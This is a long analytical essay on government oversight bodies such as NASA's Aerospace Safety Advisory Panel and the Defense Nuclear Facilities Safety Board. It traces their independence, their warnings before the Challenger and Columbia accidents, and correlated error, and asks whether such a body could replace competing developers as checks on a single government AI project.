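# Independent oversight bodies inside government technology programs, and whether they could replace competing AI developers as checks

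## What an embedded oversight body is, and why it matters for a single AI project

An embedded oversight body is a standing group that a government sets up to find errors in one of its own programs, and that depends on that program, or on the department above it, for access, money or members. Its members read documents, visit sites, question engineers and report what they think the program has missed, but they do not carry out the program's work themselves. The United States has had such bodies in its space and nuclear weapons programs for decades. Their record matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would have one government-led organization develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, which competing companies now build separately.

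### Four American examples

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) in 1967, after the fatal Apollo 1 fire, to advise on safety across NASA, the civil space agency. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* limits the panel to nine members, who review safety studies and operations plans and report to NASA's Administrator and Congress on hazards, standards and safety culture.

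NASA's Independent Verification and Validation program (IV&V) dates from 1993. NASA traces it to recommendations by the National Research Council and by the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its engineers, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, check whether the software that missions and lives depend on meets its specification and does what the mission needs.

Congress established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board) in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted ten active sites in *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The Board's members and engineers review standards, building designs and accidents, and send recommendations to the Secretary of Energy.

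JASON is a group of academic scientists, formed in 1960, that answers technical questions for the Defense Department and other agencies, often on secret subjects. In 2011 it had 30 to 40 members, who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, according to Physics Today's *Exploring JASON's past, present, and future* (2011).

The definition fits some of these four bodies better than others. ASAP and the IV&V program depend on NASA for both people and money. The President appoints the Board's members and Congress funds it, so it depends on the Department of Energy mainly for access. JASON fits least well because it oversees no single program. Agencies pay it to study particular problems, and its members depend on the agency concerned for much of the information they see.

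### Regulators, inspectors general, accident boards and competitors

Several other institutions also look for faults, and it helps to keep them apart from embedded bodies.

A regulator can refuse permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, approves commercial nuclear power plants and monitors their safety. The Board has no comparable power over weapons sites. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of those sites, and the Board's mission as informing the Secretary.

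An inspector general audits an agency's spending and investigates misconduct and waste within it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general also serves as the Board's, and examines how the Board runs itself as an agency. The Board's engineers assess whether a plutonium building would survive an earthquake.

An accident investigation board forms after a disaster, explains it and disbands. A standing body can then check whether the board's recommendations are followed. For example, ASAP's duties still include evaluating NASA's compliance with the recommendations of the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

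A competitor has no official role in another developer's project, but it looks for faults there because it stands to gain from finding them. The developer did not choose the competitor's staff and cannot cut its budget. However, the competitor has no right to see inside the project, so it has to work from the finished product and whatever the developer makes public. An embedded body is in roughly the opposite position, with a much better view of the work and much heavier obligations to the people who do it.

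### Seven measures of institutional independence

Institutional independence is the degree to which a body controls its own members, budget, agenda, access and publication. Two of the measures below, the duty to reply and the power to halt work, concern the body's leverage over the program more than its independence from it. They are included because a program could otherwise ignore even a fully independent body.

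1. Who appoints and removes the members? NASA's Administrator appoints every member of ASAP, and up to four of the nine may be NASA's own officers or employees.
2. Who pays? NASA Headquarters funds ASAP, at an estimated $700,000 a year.
3. Who controls access? The Secretary of Energy owes the Board "prompt and unfettered access" but may refuse information to anyone who lacks a clearance or does not need it for their duties.
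4. Who sets the agenda? A full-time NASA civil servant calls ASAP's meetings, approves the agendas and adjourns the sessions.
5. Who may publish? The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified JASON report of 2016 on crop production, which it had sponsored, as Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, reported.
6. Must the program reply? The Secretary of Energy has 45 days from the publication of a Board recommendation, or up to 90 if the Board agrees, to accept or reject it in writing.
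7. Can the body halt work? The Board reviews the design of every new weapons facility, but nothing it does or fails to do in that review may "delay or prevent" construction.

The Board does best on most of these, at least on paper. No more than three of its five members may come from one political party, and none may work for the Department of Energy or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors. The Board can subpoena witnesses, station inspectors at the sites and impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board reaffirms or revises it, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision and send the reasoning to six committees of Congress. If the Board judges a threat to be imminent or severe, the President decides instead. ASAP's charter, by contrast, does not require NASA to answer the panel.

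An appointing power can also weaken a body by leaving seats empty. The Board needs three members for a quorum, and it already had fewer when another member left, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. By August 2026 only one member remained, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), but this is a campaigning website's appeal to its readers and so a weak source for the count. For up to a year after the Board loses its quorum, the statute lets the chairperson issue recommendations after notifying Congress, but only if another member concurs. A Board with one member therefore cannot issue formal recommendations even during that year.

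A department can also rewrite the rules of appointment. An example from outside the four bodies is the Hanford Advisory Board, a citizens' panel on the cleanup of a former plutonium site in Washington State. Local groups nominated their own representatives to the board for some thirty years, until the Department of Energy ended that arrangement in August 2026. Cary reported in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that White House officials would choose 20 members from 25 applicants.

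The most important thing about an oversight body's funding is how many parties control it. JASON's work ran through one contract between the Defense Department and MITRE, a nonprofit research company, and other agencies commissioned studies by adding orders to that contract. In March 2019, days before the contract expired, the department cancelled the competition for its successor and offered to pay for a single study. The decision threatened every agency's access to JASON, including the department's own. Congress then directed the department to make a new arrangement (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2019). JASON depended on a contract, whereas ASAP is established by statute, so NASA's Administrator cannot simply let it lapse.

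Practice can differ from the rules on every one of these measures, and the gap has been widest for access at the weapons sites. In July 2026 Lee (2026), a member of the Board, reported to Congress that the Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight access requests in the period under review, and that some of the denials revoked access the staff had long had. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the withheld material included unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases. The statute called for "prompt and unfettered" access throughout. Scoring a body's independence therefore requires scoring what it gets in practice as well as what the law promises it.

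An oversight body's power to stop a project does not protect its members from being fired. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can withhold approval from a power plant, yet in June 2025 President Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, after he spoke out about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired a commissioner before, according to Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*.

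### Independence, detection and uptake

An oversight body can have any one of independence, detection and uptake without the others. Independence concerns the body's position. Detection means that the body finds a real fault, and uptake means that the program changes what it does because of the body's advice. People often praise a body as "independent" when they mean that it is good at finding problems or that the program listens to it.

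In a case from Nevada, the Board identified a possible earthquake hazard and asked for an evaluation but, by its own account, had not got one. PULSE is a laboratory about 1,000 feet underground where scientists combine nuclear material with high explosives, in experiments designed to avoid a self-sustaining chain reaction. Geological faults, known since at least 1989, run through its tunnels. In 2024 the Board wrote to the Secretary of Energy that neither the site's staff nor the department's nuclear weapons agency had evaluated whether those faults were active or could rupture in an earthquake. The engineers worried mainly that shaking might topple equipment onto an explosive package outside its container and set it off. The department replied that December that plans for an investigation were under way. In 2026 the Board's staff told a meeting of seismologists that no substantive action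 had followed, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*. This account comes mostly from the Board, and the danger may turn out to be small. The department's position is that the faults do not currently meet the criteria for the national database of geologically recent faults.

An oversight body can also keep detecting problems after it loses independence, because its staff do much of that work. The Board's engineers kept inspecting while it lacked a quorum. In October 2026, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, radioactive residue that workers were removing from filters ignited inside a protective box. A one-page Board report disclosed that the extinguishing system had failed to put the fire out, and that some of the first responders could not get through security because their badges lacked the right designations. La Nación's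 *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* drew on the report for its account of the accident. Detecting these problems after the accident was less useful than detecting them beforehand would have been, but it may still help the next crew.

In the reverse case, a body is independent but fails to detect problems. This is harder to document because people rarely record what a panel did not notice. JASON shows how it could happen. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, called its members "the world's most independent defence science advisers", and they had considerable freedom in how they answered questions. But the agencies posed those questions, so a study could miss a fault that no agency had thought to ask about, however candid the scientists were.

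A count of accepted recommendations is poor evidence that oversight works. A manager could appoint a friendly panel that recommends what the manager had already decided to do, and the program would then adopt every recommendation.

Even when the advice is sound and a change follows, it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused the change. In February 2026 ASAP judged NASA's plan for Artemis III, then intended as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972, to be high risk. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*, on the website SpacePolicyOnline, reports that NASA had already scheduled a press conference on the next steps of the Artemis campaign for two days after the panel's report came out. Any change of plan NASA announced there might have been partly due to the panel, which had raised many of the same concerns in earlier years. It might equally have been partly due to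 delays in the lunar lander, whose target date had slipped year by year from 2024 to 2028.

### Correlated error, and the question for AI

An overseer can also fail by relying on the same faulty source as the project it checks, and none of the seven measures detects this. For example, two friends catching a train compare watches, but both set their watches that morning by the same kitchen clock, which runs ten minutes slow. They are reassured because the watches agree, and they miss the train.

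This is correlated error, in which two checkers miss the same fault because they share assumptions, methods, data or suppliers. Suppose each of two checkers misses one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, one in ten still gets past both, and the second checker adds confidence without catching anything the first missed.

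An oversight body can have its own budget, secure members and full access and still make the same mistakes as the program it checks. The risk comes partly from the demand for competence. NASA's charter calls for recognized experts in safety, management and engineering, and the Board's statute for respected experts in nuclear safety. Many people who qualify will have trained in the same places as the people they are to check. It is much harder for a government to write rules against a shared education, or against reliance on the program's own test data, than against financial ties.

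Competing AI developers have separate managers and their own reasons to doubt one another's work. They may still share methods, data and suppliers, so how much their errors differ is an empirical question. If a government combined frontier AI development into one project, whatever checking they do for one another would stop. An appointed oversight body is the obvious substitute, because governments know how to create one and can give it access to internal work that no competitor has. But it would depend on the project, or on the department above it, for some of what it needed. Could such a body find the errors that rivals now find, and would the project act on what it found?

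## The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel from the Apollo 1 fire to Challenger

### What Congress gave the panel, and what it withheld

In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed the three astronauts inside during a ground test. NASA had no central safety organization at the time. Each program's contractors and the project offices at three space centers ran their own oversight, an arrangement the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later called a "loose federation". The people who judged whether a spacecraft was safe therefore answered to the people building it. Congress wanted an independent safety organization, so it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) in the NASA Authorization Act of 1968.

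The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) described that law in 1986. The panel's duty to review safety studies and operations plans covered only those "referred to it", and the Administrator could give it other tasks. Read literally, the law let NASA decide what the panel saw. In practice, the panel reviewed much more than that. It began reviewing the Shuttle in 1971, a decade before it flew, and reported in 1974 that examining whole programs and their management gave it more confidence than looking at safety alone.

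NASA chose the panel's part-time members and supplied its staff, which in 1984 consisted of a director and one assistant. NASA's chief engineer was automatically a member, even though he was responsible for the agency's own safety, reliability and quality work, which the panel most needed to check. Congress gave the panel no power to halt a launch.

### Warnings about the Shuttle

Once the Shuttle was flying regularly, ASAP's members and consultants held 36 fact-finding sessions in 1984 and 54 in 1985, at NASA centers, factories and launch sites. Many members and consultants came from aviation, including former executives of Douglas Aircraft, TWA and TigerAir on the 1984 panel. They had the same concerns as airline engineers, such as spare parts, brakes and the time needed to prepare a vehicle for its next flight.

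The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected above all to the word "operational", which NASA had applied to the Shuttle after its fourth flight, in 1982. In its *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1984* (1985), the panel advised NASA to stop advertising the Shuttle as operational "in the airline sense when it clearly isn't". Airliners normally fly thousands of test hours before they enter service, while each recent Shuttle launch had brought an unexpected load of repairs, replacements and modifications. The panel doubted that flights would become routine in the next five to ten years, and it warned that people grow complacent with repetition.

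The shortage of spare parts was a more concrete problem. Technicians preparing one orbiter (the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew) sometimes had to take a working component out of another. This took extra time and disturbed a system that engineers had already certified.

NASA was aiming for 24 Shuttle launches a year. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1985* (1986), finished just before the Challenger accident, called the predicted launch rates very optimistic and described 12 to 15 a year as difficult but attainable over the next two or three years. But it also praised safety practices at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews prepared the Shuttle for launch, and remarked on how few serious hardware problems the orbiters had.

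ASAP also publicly defended the program. In June 1984 a computer shut down the engines of the orbiter Discovery seconds before launch. The panel's chairman wrote to a Senate subcommittee to correct what he considered misleading press coverage. He pointed out, reasonably, that the shutdown showed the safety system working, and added that the Shuttle's safety record was "100 percent thus far". The Shuttle had flown only eleven times. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, eleven in a row would still have gone safely about 64 percent of the time, so the record was very weak evidence that the risk was low.

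### How NASA replied

NASA had no duty to answer the panel, but it did, in briefings and in writing. In August 1984 Administrator James Beggs sent a long reply to the panel's report for 1983 and told the members that he relied heavily on their advice. By January 1985 the panel considered most of its points closed, because NASA had explained its position, made a change or promised one.

The Administrator's promises to the panel were not always good evidence that NASA would follow its advice, as the case of the Shuttle's main engines shows. The panel had urged NASA to redesign the engines' high-pressure pumps fully, to give them more margin at high thrust. Beggs replied that NASA fully supported the improvements, had allocated $75.7 million for the current year's pump modifications, and was already redesigning the oxygen pump as part of a third phase of work. But NASA had eliminated that third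 phase around mid-1984. The panel reported in January 1985 that the cheaper program replacing it would not achieve all the original objectives. It advised NASA to treat 104 percent of the engines' rated thrust as normal and to use 109 percent only when a mission needed it.

The brakes were a better case. ASAP wanted engineers with airliner experience to review the landing gear, and NASA put such people on a committee. They found no threat to flight safety but could not establish why the brakes kept getting damaged. NASA added instruments and modified the parts. It rejected the panel's idea of a four-wheel main gear as very expensive, because the wings would have needed extensive changes. By January 1986 ASAP could report that steering through the nose wheel had markedly reduced the damage and that NASA had decided to develop carbon brakes. It is hard to know how much credit the panel deserves,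 because the brakes had given trouble on nearly all of the first 21 flights and NASA's own engineers could see the damage after landing.

NASA was slowest to act on the panel's advice about management. The panel had asked repeatedly for a single office to run Shuttle operations, separate from the centers that developed the hardware. In January 1985 a NASA study group was still considering the idea.

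### The booster joints

None of these warnings concerned the part that failed, a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. The company Morton Thiokol made the boosters in segments, and workers at Kennedy connected the segments at "field joints". Rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On January 28, 1986, gas escaped through one of these joints, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

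The joints had been giving trouble for two years. Inspectors found only one problem with the O-rings in a field joint on the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had "erosion", in which hot gas wore away part of a ring, or "blow-by", in which gas got past it. The Rogers Commission found no indication that ASAP had ever examined the joints' design or their problems in flight.

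ASAP had come close to finding the seal problem several times. In June 1984 its representatives visited Thiokol and Hercules, another contractor, to review a lighter booster case of wound filament that NASA planned to use for launches from California. Most of the panel's published findings on the boosters over the next two years concerned this new case, particularly how much it would flex and how strong it was in the areas between segments. After a test version failed early, the panel advised NASA not to launch with the case until engineers had settled the question of its strength with high confidence. This was probably good advice, but the steel boosters in use were leaking gas past their seals while ASAP studied the strength of the connections between segments on a case that had never flown.

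The panel also put the reuse of the steel cases on its list of subjects for 1985. The Rogers Commission later thought increased reuse was one of the changes that might explain the damage to the O-rings. ASAP's findings of January 1986 did not address reuse.

The panel's representatives even attended some of the meetings at which NASA decided whether the Shuttle was ready to fly. They were at the reviews for the tenth mission, in January 1984, and the eleventh, in March. The flight that began the run of damage took place between those two reviews. The panel's log lists only the date, the place and the names of those who went.

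### "The Silent Safety Program"

NASA's own safety staff should have caught the problem with the joints if ASAP missed it. The Rogers Commission called its chapter on the safety offices "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. No one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between Thiokol and NASA.

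Some of the trouble came from the reporting lines. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the Shuttle ready. NASA headquarters was independent of both centers but had almost nobody to do the work. Only two of the chief engineer's 20 staff worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

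NASA had also reduced the flow of information. Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the Shuttle program's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's director of safety then proposed a much narrower requirement, and the program manager's office approved it. After the accident, the director said he had wanted to "streamline" the system because the old rules were not productive now that the Shuttle was operational. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent Johnson only one copy of its monthly problem list, which went to an engineer in flight control.

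This explanation is awkward for ASAP. The panel had rejected the label "operational", but since the early 1980s it had been asking NASA to streamline the management reviews before and after each flight, which it thought still occupied too many senior people. Streamlining reviews is different from ceasing to report faults, but on this point the panel was pushing in the same direction as the managers it was supposed to check.

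Marshall's safety office did have the reports, but it never plotted the damage over time, so nobody there noticed the change after the ninth flight. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality at Marshall, told the commission that the data "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles it properly. The office also mislabeled the problem. Since 1982 NASA had classed the field joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle. Most of the problem reports listed it as "1R", the category for parts with a working backup, and some managers may have believed that a second seal would save the crew if the first failed. The contractors who kept the database still had the wrong category five weeks after the accident.

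Senior officials consequently made decisions on bad information. In spring 1985 a seal in a different booster joint, at the nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum of 0.070 inches that engineers had predicted. The booster project placed a formal "launch constraint" on the next six flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching, but did not tell anyone outside Marshall. At a readiness review that July, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, heard that a higher pressure in the leak test would minimize or eliminate the erosion. The commission concluded that the higher pressure was a likely cause of the erosion, because it blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings.

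ASAP usually joined meetings that the program was already holding, to spare NASA's engineers extra work. Its members would therefore have heard much the same account as Moore, with the same errors, which may explain why their presence at such reviews did so little good.

The commission wrote that ASAP's efforts "were not sufficiently specific and immediate" to prevent the accident, but also that the panel had contributed to NASA's safety and that its work was too broad for it to find every problem. It saw more promise in the Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, which NASA had allowed to lapse. That panel, whose members came mostly from Johnson's engineering, management and astronaut offices, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 to discuss hazards to the crew. NASA merged it into another group in 1981, when its chairman retired. The commission thought the crew safety panel might have identified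 the kinds of problems that destroyed Challenger, and it called for a strong central safety authority and a working-level panel on flight operations.

### Vaughan's comparison of outside and inside overseers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan compared the two kinds of overseer in *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*, published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1990. She argued that ASAP had autonomy but lacked continuous, detailed information about the Shuttle, while NASA's internal safety units had that information but depended on the program they were checking. If she is right, a government cannot fix either kind of body simply by making it resemble the other. Moving outside overseers into the agency, for example, would give them better information but make them more dependent.

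Marshall's reliability office fits her account well, because it held the damage reports and worked under the director responsible for the hardware. But dependence cannot fully explain its failure. The office was losing staff as the number of flights rose, and it did not need independence to plot seal damage against flight number. Johnson's safety office fits less well. It was an internal unit, but it had neither the problem reports nor experts on the boosters, and its director had proposed the rule that cut off the reports.

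ASAP had limited autonomy because NASA chose its members and paid its staff. It still criticized NASA's flight rate and its use of the word "operational" in print, and it testified to Congress, so the members evidently felt free to disagree on some large questions. They could also get detailed information when they asked for it. One report explained that engineers had reduced the number of balls in an engine pump's bearing from 13 to 12. Members with access to that kind of detail could surely have learned about the O-rings if they had looked. But they had too little time. A small group of part-timers was covering the Shuttle, the planned space station, two experimental aircraft and the safety of NASA's ordinary planes. They had to guess where the danger lay, and they focused on engines, wings and brakes.

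More information might not have helped the panel prevent the accident, because NASA's engineers would have supplied their reassuring interpretation along with the data. After a flight in January 1985, a readiness review noted erosion in two field joints and recorded that cold weather had made blow-by more likely. The reviewers still judged the condition acceptable and cleared the boosters for the next mission (Online Ethics Center, *Pre-Disaster Background*). A NASA official told reporters that a more detailed study that year had concluded that the erosion did not threaten flight safety and could be corrected without suspending flights (Los Angeles Times, *'85 Study Saw No Peril in Rocket Seal Erosion*, 1986). If the panel had asked about the joints in late 1985, it would probably have received this study. To disagree, its members and their staff of two would have needed to reanalyze the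 data themselves.

The power to halt launches would not have helped either, since ASAP had no objection to the joints. That power might have mattered for the filament-wound case, where the members had found a fault and wanted NASA to wait.

All of this involves some hindsight. The trend in the O-ring damage is obvious to anyone who knows which part failed, but in 1985 it was one set of anomalies among a great many. The official record also contains mistakes. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan recounts how errors in her own reasoning led her to find errors in the documents and turned her study of the accident into a revisionist one.

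After the accident, ASAP gave the boosters much more attention. Its representatives attended meetings of the National Research Council's panel on the motor redesign. ASAP's report for 1985 had covered the boosters third among the Shuttle's systems, after the orbiter and the main engines, but the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (1987) covered them first.

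## The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and the loss of Columbia

The Shuttle returned to flight in September 1988 with redesigned boosters and flew 87 missions without another fatal accident. On February 1, 2003, the orbiter Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank during launch and breached the left wing.

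ASAP repeatedly warned about the Shuttle between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. It objected to staff cuts and to the reasoning behind a plan to hand operations to one contractor. Later it complained about postponed improvements, decaying ground equipment and the lack of an escape system for the crew.

### Staff cuts and the single contractor

In 1991 NASA set out to cut the Shuttle's budget by three to five percent a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the cuts to a perception that NASA had overdone its reforms after Challenger and added too many layers of safety inspection. By 1994 operating costs had fallen by 21 percent. In its *Annual Report* (1995), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel told the Administrator that it had found no "show stoppers" related to safety.

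Two months later, in May 1995, the panel was much more critical. A committee headed by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, had called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended that NASA give operations to a single company, freeze the vehicle's design and reduce its safety and quality staff. The panel replied that the word "mature" "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". It had made much the same objection to "operational" ten years earlier. The panel also thought the Kraft committee had been callous in dismissing people with honest reservations as part of a "safety shield" conspiracy.

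José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that August with a more specific objection. Kennedy had always used two engineering teams, one from the contractor and one from the government, to check each other's work. Garcia thought these checks were the most important reason for the Shuttle's success, and that NASA was about to remove them to save money.

NASA took Kraft's advice. In November 1995 it chose United Space Alliance, a joint venture of the two main operations contractors, without a competition. The contract let the company earn performance fees only after it met a series of safety conditions, so NASA had not ignored the danger entirely. But in 1994 Administrator Daniel Goldin had dismissed claims that budget cuts would affect Shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap".

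The critics were only partly right about the contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk, although transferring responsibilities had created barriers to communication. The board also agreed with ASAP that Kraft's committee had mischaracterized the Shuttle.

NASA and its contractors cut the Shuttle workforce by 42 percent, from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. ASAP pointed out shortages of critical skills in several annual reports. NASA ended the downsizing in early 2000 and announced plans to hire several hundred people at its human space flight centers. The panel later wrote that this had corrected many of the problems. The warning about skills was probably the panel's most successful of the period, but NASA had already made most of the cuts when it acted. Other internal and external studies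 had also reached the same conclusion, and the director of Kennedy Space Center had threatened to resign.

### Upgrades, ground equipment and crew escape

How much to spend on improving the Shuttle depended on how long it would fly. NASA kept postponing the planned replacement date, from 2002 to 2006, then 2012, then 2020 or later. Each time, a manager could argue that an expensive improvement would be wasted on a vehicle close to retirement. NASA's spending on upgrades fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999.

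The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's report for 2000 asked NASA to plan for the number of years the Shuttle would realistically fly. NASA agreed in May 2001 and said it would be prudent to assume the Shuttle would fly until at least 2020. NASA's five-year budget for upgrades then fell by a third, from $1.836 billion in one year's request to $1.220 billion in the next, mostly because operating costs were rising within a fixed total. The panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) called NASA's response good but "negated by external constraints".

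Those constraints came largely from outside the agency. In 1994 the White House budget office had ruled that any overspending on the International Space Station must come out of the human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. Some of the upgrades also had technical problems. ASAP had expected a new electric power unit to reduce risk more than any other proposed change to the orbiter, but it exceeded its budget and weight limit, and NASA cut it back to a technology study. *Space Shuttle Safety Upgrades*, an audit by NASA's own Office of Inspector General, found that the approved upgrades had adequate funds for 2002 but noted that ASAP and Congress were worried about later years.

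The ground equipment was in worse condition. At Kennedy, NASA had hung nets and built a sub-roof inside the Vehicle Assembly Building to stop falling concrete from hitting the Shuttle. In 2000 NASA identified 100 items of ground equipment and buildings that needed immediate attention. It then asked the White House for $600 million to deal with them and got nothing. ASAP's report for 2000 called for a detailed plan and budget to repair the facilities at Kennedy. NASA agreed in May 2001 that significant investment was needed, but said the latest budget had funded no new initiatives. Congress later added $25 million for the Vehicle Assembly Building.

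ASAP also wanted a way for the crew to escape. Astronauts could leave the Shuttle only below 20,000 feet, in a controlled glide. NASA again agreed with the panel and began another study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urged NASA to Develop Shuttle Escape*, the agency had considered various designs over the years and judged most of them unworkable or prohibitively expensive. Former panel member Seymour Himmel said every design that contractors had studied would have cost more than a new vehicle, and Richard Blomberg, who chaired the panel until 2002, pointed out that the added weight and explosives would create new dangers. The panel also made one inexpensive request, that NASA formally document why it accepted the risk of flying without an escape system.

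NASA rarely disagreed with the panel in writing. The first five findings in the panel's report for 2000 all concerned the Shuttle, and NASA answered "concur" to every one. One warned that the lines of the orbiter's three hydraulic systems ran so close together that a single failure nearby could disable them all. NASA added that its own analyses had found no credible failure of this kind. The panel closed the item on the grounds that NASA had "evaluated the arrangement" and was satisfied. With a staff of three, the panel could hardly have repeated the analyses.

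NASA moved closer to ASAP's position in November 2002, when Columbia was already being prepared for its last flight. It shifted money to the Shuttle and the Space Station from a program to develop their successors, then requested $281.4 million to begin extending the Shuttle's service life.

### The change of members in 2001

In April 2001 NASA adopted a new charter for ASAP that required members to rotate. Soon afterwards it asked two consultants and five of the nine members to step down, and a sixth member left at about the same time.

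The dispute about NASA's motives became public two days after Columbia broke up. Broad and Hulse (2003), in *Experts fired after questioning safety*, reported that some of the dismissed members thought the agency had wanted to suppress their criticism. Himmel, one of them, said the members "were telling it like it was", according to *NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety* (2003). The sixth member, retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, had been so upset by the dismissals that he quit.

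NASA conceded that it had forced the members out but said it wanted people with newer skills. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that those who left had served an average of 12 years. She also denied that the decision had anything to do with "shooting the messenger", as quoted in Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa*.

The order of events weakens the charge of retaliation. Broad and Hulse placed the removals after a warning "last year" (2002), but the panel's own report dates them to soon after April 2001, so ASAP's strongest warnings came from the new panel. The February 2001 report could still have annoyed NASA, although NASA formally accepted its main recommendation that May.

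The choice of replacements also supports NASA's account to some extent. Five of the six new members had already been consultants to the panel, which filled the vacancies using a succession plan it had drawn up earlier. Some of them came from the Shuttle program. Robert Sieck had run Shuttle processing at Kennedy, and Otto Goetz had been chief engineer for the main engines at Marshall. Few outsiders could know the vehicle as well as they did, but they may also have shared more of its engineers' assumptions. The old panel also had NASA veterans, including Himmel.

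Replacing most of the panel at once is harder to justify. Twelve years is a long time to advise one agency, but NASA could have staggered the replacements over several years. ASAP reported that the upheaval delayed its work and that the new people were only becoming fully integrated at the end of 2001. The evidence doesn't settle whether NASA meant to punish anyone, but it shows that NASA could remove a majority of its safety advisers by rewriting their charter.

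### Blomberg's warning and O'Keefe's answer

Blomberg remained chairman through the change of members until his term ended in March 2002. On April 18 he presented the panel's latest report to a House subcommittee. He wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, that he had "never been as concerned for Space Shuttle safety" in almost 15 years with the panel.

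Blomberg gave an example from that month, when a weld in a fuel line had failed during a countdown and delayed the launch. The line was on a mobile platform that NASA had built for the Apollo program, and nobody had inspected the weld for many years. He thought the platform might be starting to fail in ways its engineers did not expect, and that other old parts of the system would too.

Ten months later, after the accident, Senator John McCain asked Sean O'Keefe, Goldin's successor as Administrator, how to reconcile this testimony with NASA's assurances in 2001 that the Shuttle was safe. According to Lytle, O'Keefe replied that the panel had been worried about later years, and that he knew of no concern about "current flight operations".

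O'Keefe's answer fairly summarized much of what the panel had said. Blomberg had told Congress that his concern was not for "the present flight or the next or perhaps the one after that". The panel had stressed that "safety has not yet been compromised" and that the program always met its requirements for operating at an acceptable level of risk.

But O'Keefe left out Blomberg's reason for concern, which was that "nobody will know for sure when the safety margin has been eroded too far". If this was true, NASA could not assume for long that its flights were still safe. Blomberg had exempted only the flight then under way and one or two more, and Columbia's last launch came nine months after he spoke. O'Keefe was right about the panel's view of flights in early 2002 but wrong to treat the warning as irrelevant to a flight in 2003.

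The panel was partly responsible for this reading. Blomberg also told the subcommittee that he had never seen an operation as safety conscious as NASA's human space flight programs. A busy administrator could easily have taken this as permission to keep flying while looking for more money.

### Foam

The foam came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the leading edge of the left wing, according to the accident board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now. On the way back to Earth, superheated air entered through the hole the foam had made. Foam had hit orbiters before without causing major damage, and O'Keefe compared the foam to a Styrofoam cooler flying off a pickup truck.

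ASAP did not raise foam strikes in its Shuttle findings for 2001, the last it published before the accident. It discussed debris only as a danger to the main engines' nozzles, where an impact could cause leaks and shut an engine down early. It also noted that NASA had updated 50 drawings of the orbiter's heat-shielding tiles, and that an overhaul of Columbia had found backup wires running in the same bundles as the wires they backed up. The panel may have discussed foam in earlier years, since one of its reports from the early 1990s had a separate section on the external tank. But the accident board's staff went through every ASAP report, and the board's history of the years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents mentions no warning from the panel about foam.

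Following ASAP's advice would probably not have saved Columbia. The upgrades it wanted included better engine monitoring, new cockpit displays and separate wiring, none of which would have kept foam on the tank or protected the wing. The escape systems NASA had studied could not work during reentry, and none could have been ready in time. A larger and more experienced workforce might have taken the foam more seriously, but this is speculation.

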